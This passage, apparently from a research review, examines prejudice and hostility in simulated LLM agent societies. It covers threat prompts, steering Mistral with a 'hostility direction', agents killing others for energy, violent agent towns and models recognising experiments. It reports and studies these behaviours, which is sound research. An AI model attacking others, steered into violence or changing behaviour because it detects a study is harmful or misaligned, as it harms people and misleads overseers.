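This is some of the most direct evidence that agents dehumanise an out-group, but it comes from questionnaires rather than from what the agents said to one another. The researchers also combined the animalistic and mechanistic items into one score, so we can't tell which form increased. All the items are unflattering, so an agent that simply disliked the other group might agree with them.

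Symbolic threat increased in-group bias more than realistic threat did (0.39 against 0.28). Bias here means how much more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind agents rated their own group than the other group. Biased agents tended to stay biased, and they committed more hostile acts in the next hour. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that symbolic threat led to hostile acts almost entirely by increasing bias, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. The evidence for that contrast is weak because, although the estimated direct effect of symbolic threat is zero, its 95 per cent interval (−0.21 to 0.21) includes the 0.17 estimated for realistic threat.

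A milder form of discrimination appeared when the researchers had six agents with businesses or senior jobs recruit staff from the town. Employers and candidates were less likely to decide in favour of someone from the other group, and both kinds of threat widened the gap.

#### Why didn't hateful talk lead to hostile acts?

Agents that used more hateful language overall also committed more hostile acts (correlation 0.80). But an agent that used more hateful language than usual in one hour was not more hostile in the next hour. The estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.05, interval −0.11 to 0.00). The researchers interpret hateful language as a passing expression of threat that does not itself cause further hostility.

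Another possible explanation is that the agents' sense of danger could barely change in this design. Hateful talk could lead to violence by convincing people that another group is dangerous. But throughout the three days, agents in the threat conditions rated the threat at close to 7 on a 7-point scale, and the others rated it at close to 1. Propaganda could hardly frighten the threatened agents further, and the program kept reminding the others that they felt safe. The classifier for hateful language was also unreliable, with an F1 score of 0.61, and such errors can hide a weak effect.

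The finding therefore doesn't contradict Enock and Over, whose participants supported more harm to a political party after reading animal insults about it. Those participants could change their minds about the party. A better test would be to give agents a threat statement once, or not at all, and then vary how much hateful talk they hear.

### Contact, majorities and segregation

More peaceful contact with the other group in one hour predicted fewer hostile acts in the next (coefficient −0.46). If the coefficient is per standard deviation of contact, each additional standard deviation predicted about 37 per cent fewer hostile acts. Neither kind of threat changed how often peaceful contact occurred.

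The researchers did not assign contact at random, so it may not have caused the reduction in hostility. An agent that spends an hour serving customers from both groups will probably spend the next hour doing the same, so it has more contact and commits fewer hostile acts. Contact had no detectable effect on in-group bias or hateful language. If it did reduce hostility, it apparently did so without making the agents think better of each other.

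In 160 further simulations, the researchers varied where the groups lived and how large they were. In segregated towns, each group's homes were close together. In unequal towns, 20 agents belonged to the majority and 5 to the minority. The researchers told the agents nothing about either arrangement.

Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that segregation made minority agents less hostile and majority agents more hostile. Their town-level coefficients are −0.95 for segregation, 0.51 for majority status and 1.03 for the interaction. The size of the effects depends on whether the researchers coded the variables as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. With either coding, segregation reduced the minority's rate of hostility by at least 60 per cent, but raised the majority's by only 8 or 17 per cent. In segregated towns, the majority was clearly more hostile than the minority. In mixed towns, it was more hostile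 under the first coding but less hostile under the second. None of these structural effects was statistically significant in the model of individual agents.

Majority agents also had peaceful contact with the other group less often, partly because each had only 5 outsiders to meet, while each minority agent had 20.

### Adding hostility to the model's activations

The researchers also looked for threat and hostility in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. They gave Mistral 20 everyday encounters with a member of Group B, such as someone sitting very close when other seats are free, and instructed it to respond either with hostility or calmly. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for calm responses from the average for hostile responses and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "hostility direction", $v$.

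To steer the model, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations $h$ in some of the upper layers while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

They tested this on 20 new encounters with no instruction to be hostile or calm. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (friendly) to 5 (extremely hostile). They also derived directions for realistic and symbolic threat from the statements used in the town. The table shows the average ratings without steering and with $\alpha = 2$.

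| Direction | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Realistic threat | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.33 | 1.70 |

Adding the hostility direction changed the model's answer about someone who kept talking during a film from a polite request for quiet to shouting, a taser and murder. But the researchers had obtained this direction by instructing the model to be hostile, so adding it back is much like repeating the instruction outside the prompt. The result is useful for monitoring because it shows that the model can represent hostile behaviour and that these activations can produce it, but it doesn't show that feeling threatened makes the model hostile.

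The threat directions come closer to testing that, and their effects were small. GPT-4o's instructions defined 2 as neutral, so the average response was still between friendly and neutral after steering towards threat. Stronger steering made the model repeat itself and lose track of the situation.

The activations also do not explain why realistic threat produced more hostile acts than symbolic threat in the town. Abdurahman and colleagues measured how far the threat statements moved the model along the hostility direction. Symbolic threat alone moved it furthest, followed by both threats together and then realistic threat alone. If this movement were the main cause of hostile acts, symbolic threat should have had the largest effect on them. This order does not fit well with the sequence the researchers describe, in which threat statements activate hostility and hostility leads to aggression.

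### How much did the prompts decide?

Telling an agent that it strongly feels physically threatened works much like giving it a persona prompt for a frightened or resentful character. When agents are told this repeatedly and then report feeling threatened, their reports mainly reflect what they were told. The simulation can still show what a model predicts a threatened person would do, since the researchers never scripted particular hostile acts. But it can't show whether agents would come to see another group as a threat without being told that they feel threatened.

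Agents that faced no threat received repeated reminders from the program that they felt safe. These reminders may have made them unusually peaceful, which could explain some of the difference between conditions. A fifth condition with group labels but no statements about feelings would have separated the effect of the threat from the effect of the reminders.

The stronger effect of realistic threat may depend on its wording. The researchers combined economic and physical threat, and a threat of physical attack gives an agent an obvious reason to confront the other group, while a threat to its traditions is more likely to prompt complaints or avoidance. An experiment with economic threat alone might find a smaller difference between realistic and symbolic threat. The researchers did not test other prompt wordings, and Chen found that rewording a prompt could eliminate an agent's history effect.

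The choice of model limits the results further. In preliminary tests, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 showed no hostility or refused to act negatively towards the other group, so the researchers used Mistral, which has fewer such restrictions. This is reasonable for studying how conflict might develop, but it means the study estimates the effect of threat on a model chosen because it could show hostility. The same statements apparently had no such effect on the models most people used at the time.

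### Aggression over scarce resources

Some agents become aggressive even when nobody has told them that they feel threatened. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where every move used energy and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but set no goal, not even survival.

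In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other three OpenAI models and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of its trials. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, though one might expect it to rise, since games usually permit attacks that would be wrong in real life. The figures fit six trials per model and prompt, so this is a fall from five attacks to one.

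These agents belonged to no groups, so they attacked competitors rather than outsiders. In larger simulations with two rich patches of energy, agents gathered around each patch and sometimes moved in step with their neighbours. The researchers describe these clusters as distinct social groups but do not report either cluster attacking the other.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) likens agents competing for a limited resource to *Lord of the Flies*, a novel about stranded boys who split into hostile factions. In each round, every agent decided separately whether to request one unit from a system with a fixed capacity. Three "tribes" formed, which the researchers call aggressive (27.3 per cent of agents), conservative (24.7 per cent) and opportunistic (48.1 per cent). The agents often did worse than they would have by tossing coins, and more capable agents overloaded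 the system more often. But the tribes are types of strategy, and the aggression is not directed at another group. An aggressive agent requests the resource often, which hurts every other agent, including the other aggressive ones.

Competition between teams can increase cooperation. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) grouped agents into teams for a tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents cooperated substantially more when repeated play was combined with rivalry between teams, even in one-off encounters. Most of the models Lee tested also showed less favouritism when told that their groups were competing. Competition therefore does not reliably make agents hostile, as it did the schoolboys in Sherif's study.

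### Violence in towns without assigned groups

Longer simulations give conflict more time to develop. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns for 15 days from the same starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of them. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, could vote on rules, and lost abilities if they failed to maintain their resources. They could take more than 120 actions, including hugging, punching and intimidating one another.

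Outcomes varied widely between the towns, according to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, all ten agents were gone within four days, after extreme violence. The Gemini 3 Flash town kept all ten but had violent conflict and destruction of property. The GPT-5-mini town lost all its agents with little violence, so losing every agent is not in itself a sign of aggression. The mixed town kept three agents. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports 180 crimes in the Grok town.

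Nobody told these agents that they felt threatened, so the simulations are better evidence of spontaneous aggression than the threat study. However, the researchers supplied the means of violence and ran only one town per model. One early punch in these simulations can lead to days of retaliation, so a second Grok town might have turned out quite differently. A high crime count is also weak evidence of intergroup bias, because the agents had no assigned in-group or out-group and some of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation between individuals.

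The mixed town provides more direct evidence of how groups affect behaviour. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on a given model behaved differently there than among copies of themselves. This fits Chen's finding that agents adopt the behaviour they observe.

### Polarisation without hostility

Agents can also come to hold extreme opinions without attacking anyone. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) placed five extremists among 104 agents discussing a congressional election. The extremists' prompts instructed them never to change their views, while the other agents kept ordinary personas. The researchers used 7-point scales to measure how far the population's average opinion moved towards the extremists' position.

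The average moved by 2.8 to 2.9 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The averages include the five extremists among the 104 agents, but these could account for at most 0.3 points even if each had moved across the whole scale, so most of the movement came from ordinary agents. Refusals can't explain Claude's smaller shift, because none of the models refused or added disclaimers.

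The researchers compared agents' opinions at the end with those at the start, so some of the movement might have happened in a discussion without extremists. Most agents moved towards the same extreme, which looks more like mass persuasion than a split between two hostile camps. They measured opinions about the election, not how agents treated those who disagreed.

By contrast, the simple learning programs that Caticha and colleagues studied split into two camps even when none of them had a group bias.

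## Do models exaggerate or soften human prejudice?

Most of the experiments described so far had no human participants, so they can't show whether a model is more or less prejudiced than the people it portrays. Abdurahman and colleagues had to choose a less restricted model to see any hostility, which suggests that popular models understate it. But the partisan personas in other experiments sounded angrier than most voters. Researchers who compare models with fictional characters, survey respondents and social media users find that models exaggerate in some cases and understate in others.

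### Villains without cunning

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models can play bad people. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave 18 versions of leading models a profile of each character and a scene to act in. Another language model then looked for behaviour that didn't fit the profile and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

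$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_{\max} + 0.15T$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_{\max}$ is the worst single rating and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks.

Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists. The total drop of 0.59 is about what a model would lose for one more minor lapse per character.

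Models lost the most marks when playing hypocritical and deceitful villains. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a queen tries to seduce a king to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats. A toxicity classifier would probably rate that version as more hostile than the original, so the model had softened the characters' deceit but not their aggression. This matters for simulating prejudice because discrimination is often polite. For example, a landlord may falsely tell an unwanted tenant that a flat is taken, which is the kind of calculated deceit the models portrayed badly.

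Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayal of villains, citing the Claude models, which ranked much lower at playing villains than at general chat. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worse than any Claude model did. Models also lost more marks on villains described as loyal than on those described as cruel or manipulative, although loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. The scoring model may also be poor at detecting subtle malice.

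A later study by Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, provides better evidence about the cause. They had five open models play 211 characters and found the same weakness, which human raters confirmed. In scenes with several characters, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.8 when the cast was mostly moral and 35.6 when it was mostly immoral. The researchers also compared a model before and after training on preferences between answers. This training raised fidelity slightly for moral casts, from 15.9 to 16.7, but cut it for immoral casts, from 13.4 to 7.0.

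Further training may also make models worse at imitating ordinary people. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell models' social media replies from human ones at least 85 per cent of the time. Replies from models without instruction tuning were the hardest to detect.

Both villain studies tested models that are about a year old or older. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* includes survey ratings from newer Claude models, but those ratings can't show how well the models play a villain.

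### Answers that are too respectable

People tend to give survey answers that they think others will approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) found that language models favoured socially approved answers even more than real respondents did. They created 5,441 simulated respondents with the same overall mix of ages, races, parties and other characteristics as the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters. Two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions as these respondents, on subjects such as refugees, racial diversity and health insurance.

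Asking in neutral terms what "this respondent" would think brought two of the three models closer to the survey results. But most of the average improvements were not reliable across questions, so rewording only partly solves the problem.

The approved answer was also the more left-wing one on every question that the researchers could classify, so the models may have had a political lean as well as a tendency to choose approved answers. The survey probably understates human prejudice, because people also give approved answers in surveys. If so, the models' answers are even further from people's private views than the comparison suggests.

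### Partisans who are too partisan

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned individual ANES respondents into personas and asked each persona to rate its warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, a question the real respondents had also answered. The gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other was about 15 points larger among the personas than among the people they represented.

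The personas, which ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, also gave their own party nearly every good trait on a list and the other party every bad one. All the simulated Democrats described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. ANES has no matching question, so the size of this error is unknown, but real partisans are unlikely to agree so completely.

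Part of the exaggeration probably arose when the researchers converted respondents' ratings into sentences for the prompt. The prompt said that a persona hated any politician the respondent had rated 10 or below and loved any politician rated 90 or above. Removing these lines reduced the warmth gap to the human level but left the judgements of character unchanged. Those became milder only after the researchers also removed the line stating the persona's party, which made the warmth gap smaller than the human one. A researcher who checked only the warmth ratings at the first step would have wrongly concluded that the personas were realistic.

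The same wording also affected which agents formed ties in a simulated version of Twitter. Agents with full personas formed almost no cross-party ties, whereas 21.5 per cent of ties between US legislators on the real Twitter were cross-party. Removing the partisan lines from the agents' private instructions brought the simulated share much closer to the real one, but removing them only from the public profiles had little effect. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer did not reduce the political division, so extra detail doesn't necessarily make a persona more moderate.

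Recent models still exaggerate the difference between parties. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The table compares the models' answers with human answers to 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 means the two match.

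| Simulated answers relative to human ones | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1 Sol placed the parties more than twice as far apart as they really were, and its personas varied less than half as much as real members of the same party. It was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more accurate. However, its answers may have been more consistent with one another because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered each question separately.

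*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of Republican and Democratic positions with the real averages and with people's own guesses. People exaggerate the differences between the parties, and the models exaggerated them more. The questions concerned policy, so the results show that models exaggerate differences between groups, but not that they exaggerate hostility.

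A faithful simulation should reproduce some human exaggeration. Partisans overestimate how prone the other side is to subversion, and *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) uses this misperception to test simulated partisans. A simulated Republican with an overly dark view of Democrats may therefore be realistic, unless the simulation is more hostile than most Republicans are.

Models also do not always err in the same direction. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compares simulated social networks with the political contacts real respondents reported. The size and direction of the errors depended on the model and the prompt.

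### Caricature and flattening

A model can also make a persona talk about its identity when a real person would talk about the question. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call an answer a caricature if it is recognisably the persona's and exaggerates what is distinctive about it. When they asked GPT-4 for comments about computers and electronics, its "person" discussed the topic, while its "nonbinary person" mostly discussed identity.

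To measure this, the researchers placed each text on an axis between words typical of the persona and words typical of the topic. The exaggeration score is

$$E = \frac{c_{pt} - c_t}{c_p - c_t}$$

Here $c$ is a text's average similarity to the persona end of the axis. The subscript $pt$ marks text by the persona about the topic, $t$ marks text by an unspecified person about the topic, and $p$ marks text by the persona with no set topic. If the three similarities are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the persona sounded as stereotypical when writing about the topic as it did with no set topic.

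In GPT-4's simulated forum comments, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones, probably because they gave the model less to write about. The score compares GPT-4's comments only with other GPT-4 output, so it can't show how far they differ from what real people write. It can also miss stereotypes, as when the woman persona scored low even though one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner.

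In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking as members of a group and others imitating a group they did not belong to. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the answers of four models were closer to those of the members or those of the imitators.

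When asked what life is like in America, the persona of a white person gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4's persona of a person with impaired vision said they couldn't see the crowds at the border. A persona can express what outsiders imagine a group thinks, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to study that group's prejudices. But the effect varied by question and disappeared when people and models judged whether messages were offensive.

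The models also made members of a simulated group sound too much alike. The researchers sorted answers to a question into five positions, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three of them. Making GPT-4's word choice more random turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as human ones.

The researchers attribute flattening to a training loss that favours likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model would minimise that loss by matching the full range of human answers, including rare ones. Later training or the short persona prompt may contribute more. The models date from 2023, but the narrow range of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers suggests that flattening remains a problem.

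### How can both be true?

A model can make the typical member of a group more prejudiced than in reality while leaving out the most prejudiced members. Suppose real partisans' hostility to the other side follows a bell curve, with an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About 7 per cent of them score above 90, and about 31 per cent score below 50. Now suppose a model raises the average to 70 but cuts the standard deviation to 8, about the same reduction as in GPT-6.1 Sol's policy answers. Fewer than 1 per cent of its personas then score above 90, and fewer than 1 per cent score below 50, so the model leaves out most of the most hostile partisans and nearly all the tolerant ones.

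Models may also shift every group towards socially acceptable answers while widening the gaps between groups. If 60 per cent of real Democrats and 40 per cent of real Republicans support admitting more refugees, a model might put those figures at 90 and 50. Both parties would then appear more welcoming to refugees than they are, and the gap between them would double from 20 points to 40.

Whether models soften or exaggerate people's views can depend on how much information the prompt contains. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real users of X. When given only a user's political leaning, most models often wrote neutral replies. DeepSeek, for example, expressed pro-Republican views in about 45 per cent of its replies as Republican users, but in 95 per cent when it was given users' profiles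 and past posts instead. The same change reduced the share of neutral replies it wrote for neutral users from 71 to 13 per cent. The past posts also made the models' language more toxic, and the models exaggerated right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

In a related result, Michailidis and colleagues found that simulated Republicans were more reluctant than simulated Democrats to follow opponents after the lines about party and voting were removed. Some observations of real networks show the same pattern, but recent experiments with people found equal preferences in both parties. This mixed evidence is another reason to doubt that the extra hostility of the conservative personas in Prama's experiment reflects a difference between real voters.

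### Do simulated societies test what they claim to test?

The design of a simulation can introduce further errors when many agents interact. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, expanded September 2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers and sets out six principles for studies that draw conclusions about human societies.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different characteristics | 85.4% |
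| Interaction | Agents respond to one another | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain what happened earlier | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence from people | 36.1% |

The audit found that 91.1 per cent of studies broke at least one principle and only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six. An earlier review of 39 papers found a similar figure, 89.7 per cent. The category for stereotypes and social bias contained only six studies, none of which met the realism requirement.

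To see whether these faults matter, the researchers repeated five experiments with better designs. In one, agents were supposed to follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The share of relationships that fitted this rule fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent when the prompts no longer revealed it and agents had to learn about one another through conversation. In another, the share of agents believing a false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent when the researchers removed an instruction to show confirmation bias. In a third, on how social networks grow, the main pattern still appeared after the redesign.

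The figure of 91.1 per cent sounds worse than it is. A study fails if it breaks any one of the six principles, and if the principles were independent, only about 4 per cent of studies would meet all six at the rates in the table. Breaking one principle also doesn't make a result false, as the network experiment shows.

Some of the judgements are also uncertain. When six language models were used to judge whether prompts were too controlling, GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73 per cent. The models sometimes flagged ordinary personality descriptions, even though human experts considered them necessary.

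Unawareness is the hardest principle to satisfy. When the researchers showed six recent models the instructions for each study, the models identified its purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases, up from 50.8 per cent for older models in the earlier review. But asking a model to name an experiment prompts it to look for one, and an agent that recognises an experiment may not act on that knowledge. Some agents in the friends-and-enemies experiment apparently did, since they cited the theory in their reasoning. One possible remedy is to use models trained only on historical text, since text written up to 1950, for example, could not include Tajfel's results.

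Chen cites this critique and answers it with the scripted histories. Agents that were just reproducing the textbook result would not have switched to favouring the other group when their own group did. This is a good reply to the claim that the history effect is only recall, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

The PIMMUR principles do not cover studies of how AI agents themselves behave, so the favouritism that Lee and Chen found is still a fact about those agents. The principles also allow researchers to build in a factor if they are studying its effects. Abdurahman and colleagues told agents that they felt threatened, which is acceptable in a study of how threatened agents behave.

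### What can a researcher infer about people?

Simulations can suggest what to test in people. For instance, Chen found that a public reprimand restores favouritism towards a group better than an apology does. That finding describes only certain models, but an experiment with human groups could check whether it also holds for people.

Simulations are a poor guide to how common or how strong a prejudice is. Halving the simulated gap between two groups wouldn't reliably correct for exaggeration, because simulated party gaps ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 times the human ones across the models and surveys that Bang and colleagues tested. Estimates of how many people hold extreme views are even less reliable, since flattening removes the unusual members of a group.

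Real survey data can reduce these errors. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a stable level of interest in politics, a set of values and some disagreements with its party, then adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. On one survey, this brought the correlation between unrelated issues in Qwen's answers down to 1.10 times the human level. Telling personas to hold mixed views, or making their answers more random, mainly caused them to contradict themselves when asked again. But the better method needs the party totals in advance, so researchers can't use it to measure the prejudices of a population that nobody has surveyed.

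Agreement with one human result is also weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. None of the personas that Michailidis and colleagues tried matched human warmth ratings, willingness to follow opponents and network ties all at once. If researchers adjust a prompt until it matches one of these results, they need a different human result to test it. They should also repeat the simulation with other models and wordings, and check how removing each part of the persona changes the results.

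Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept simulated participants in some cases, such as pilot studies or work that would expose people to distressing material. A researcher could reasonably use abuse generated by a model to find confusing questions in a survey about prejudice before giving the survey to people. Evidence about a group's attitudes would still have to come from its members.

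## How much of this comes from the training data?

The usual explanation for these biases is that models learned them from prejudiced text. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the "We are" and "They are" study, Savcisens (2025) names biased training data as the likely source. This must be true in a broad sense, because a model starts with random parameters and has to learn everything it does. But a model could learn to favour a group in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

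### Four possible sources

| Source of the bias | What the model has learned | Where the bias should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Copied associations | Certain words often occur near a real group's name | With real groups, in much the same form every time, but not with invented groups |
| A general us-and-them pattern | Writers tend to praise "us" and criticise "them" | With any groups, including bare pronouns and arbitrary labels |
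| Recall of experiments | People in studies like Tajfel's favour their own group | Mostly in tasks that resemble the published ones |
| Imitation of the prompt | Text tends to continue the way it began | After biased examples, and in whichever direction they point |

No single explanation fits all the results so far. When models make characters in finance disproportionately Jewish, they are probably copying an association from their training data. Favouritism in sentences that begin "We are" suggests a more general pattern, because those sentences don't name a group. Chen gave agents scripted histories, and the agents changed sides when the history did, as we would expect if they were imitating.

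The bias can also come from several sources at once. A model playing a Republican may draw both on what people write about Democrats and on a general habit of criticising "them". Filtering hateful passages out of the training text could weaken both, but the model could still recall an experiment or imitate a prompt.

### Training on partisan tweets

The most direct test is to change the training text and measure the bias again. Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so Hu and colleagues took existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families and trained them further to predict tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The researchers then repeated the sentence-completion test.

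| | Before the tweets | After the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a positive sentence, "We are" compared with "They are" | 86% higher | 361% higher |
| Odds of a negative sentence, "They are" compared with "We are" | 83% higher | 550% higher |

The 2024 preprint by Hu and colleagues gives 82 per cent instead of 83. The odds ratio for derogation rose from 1.83 to 6.50, a factor of about 3.6, and the odds ratio for favouritism rose from 1.86 to 4.61, a factor of about 2.5. If 10 per cent of a model's "We are" sentences were negative both before and after training on the tweets, the share of negative "They are" sentences would have risen from about 17 per cent to 42 per cent. The researchers say the models became roughly five times more hostile, which is more than the increase in the odds ratio for derogation.

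Some of the increase probably reflects a change of subject. In one example, GPT-2 described "them" as capable of bringing about change before the extra training, and as evil Democrats who had failed America after training on Republican tweets. The model therefore learned from the tweets whom "they" usually refers to in partisan writing, as well as how to describe those people. The partisan persona prompts had the same problem.

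#### Removing the biased sentences

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the subject political but varied how much of the text was biased. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on seven versions of the tweets. One version was complete. The other six left out half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both.

Removing half of either kind reduced the biases only slightly, and removing all of either kind reduced them further. When the researchers removed all of both kinds, the biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and favouritism almost disappeared. The model had still been trained on many partisan tweets, so partisan subject matter alone doesn't explain the earlier increase.

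Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" had a surprisingly small effect. If the training text contains 400 positive and 600 other sentences about "us", removing 200 of the positive ones cuts the odds of a positive sentence from 400/600 to 200/600, which halves the odds ratio for favouritism. A model that matched the proportions in the text should therefore have become much less biased. Perhaps the filter missed many of the relevant sentences, or the model learned some of its bias from tweets that used neither pronoun. There is a hint of this in the preprint, where a model trained on Republican tweets without the negative sentences about "them" still became slightly more negative about "them".

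The researchers chose which sentences to remove from the tweets using VADER, a program that rates sentiment with word lists and rules, and scored the model's output with a trained classifier. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one classifier. But both tools measure sentiment, so a model could pass the test and still describe outsiders with polite condescension. None of the seven versions had the same number of sentences removed at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from having a smaller amount of partisan text.

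The experiments show that small models readily learn a general us-and-them pattern from text, but not how much of a large model's bias comes from such text. The largest model in the study had only about 3 billion parameters, and each model was trained on the tweets last. A few million hostile sentences scattered through trillions of words of other text might have much less effect.

### Would leaving out social media help?

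If partisan tweets make a model more hostile, a model trained without social media might be less biased. OLMoE, a small open model that Prama and colleagues tested as a case study, seems to fit this idea. Its training data had no separate collection of social media posts, and its "They are" sentences averaged 12.7 on the judge's scale. The averages for the paper's five main models were between 45 and 64.

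However, most of OLMoE's training data is filtered text from web crawls, which can include forums, blogs and comment pages. Hu and colleagues found both favouritism and derogation in all four web-text collections they examined, including C4, a filtered web crawl. Leaving out social media would therefore not have kept this bias out of OLMoE's training data.

OLMoE also differs from the other models in size. According to *OLMoE*, the paper that introduced it, the model has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token. A weaker model may write vaguer sentences, and a judge will find little bias in a sentence that isn't clearly about a group. Partisan personas raised OLMoE's hostility by less than 10 points, which could mean either that it had learned little partisan hostility or that it played partisans poorly.

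Model size is not an established explanation either, since Hu and colleagues found no less favouritism in smaller models than in larger ones of the same family. But they measured sentiment, while Prama and colleagues used a judge that may react differently to vague text. OLMoE differs from the other models in its data, size and training, so we can't tell from its results which difference matters. Because its training data is public, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with social media added, and compare them.

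### Do models recall the experiments?

Models have probably read many descriptions of Tajfel's work, so an agent that favours its own group may be repeating a known result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this argument about an experiment on social conventions. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a word, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Eventually the whole population used one word without anyone coordinating them.

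Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may have learned from published research how such games end. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They predicted less reliably that everyone would settle on the same word.

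These answers are weak evidence of recall, because a model can work out from the rules that a successful choice is worth repeating. An agent also can't predict from the theory which word will win. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiment, accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that training data can spoil some simulations. But they maintain that populations of models can still organise themselves, in ways that depend on the model.

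The objection is more serious for minimal-group experiments. An agent that has memorised Tajfel's result can reproduce it by giving more to its own group. Disguising the experiment may not help, since Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognise the structure of a game even when researchers change its symbols. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would also have to run it with people to get human results for comparison.

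Chen's two versions of the points task offer some indirect evidence. The label effect was usually much larger in the free version, which is closer to Tajfel's task. We would expect this difference if the agents were recalling training data, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agents are less generous to their group when they have to give something up.

Knowledge of research can influence people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that, in coordination games, economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts. But researchers can recruit people who have never studied the subject, whereas nearly every large model has been trained on text about it.

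#### When a prompt describes a bias

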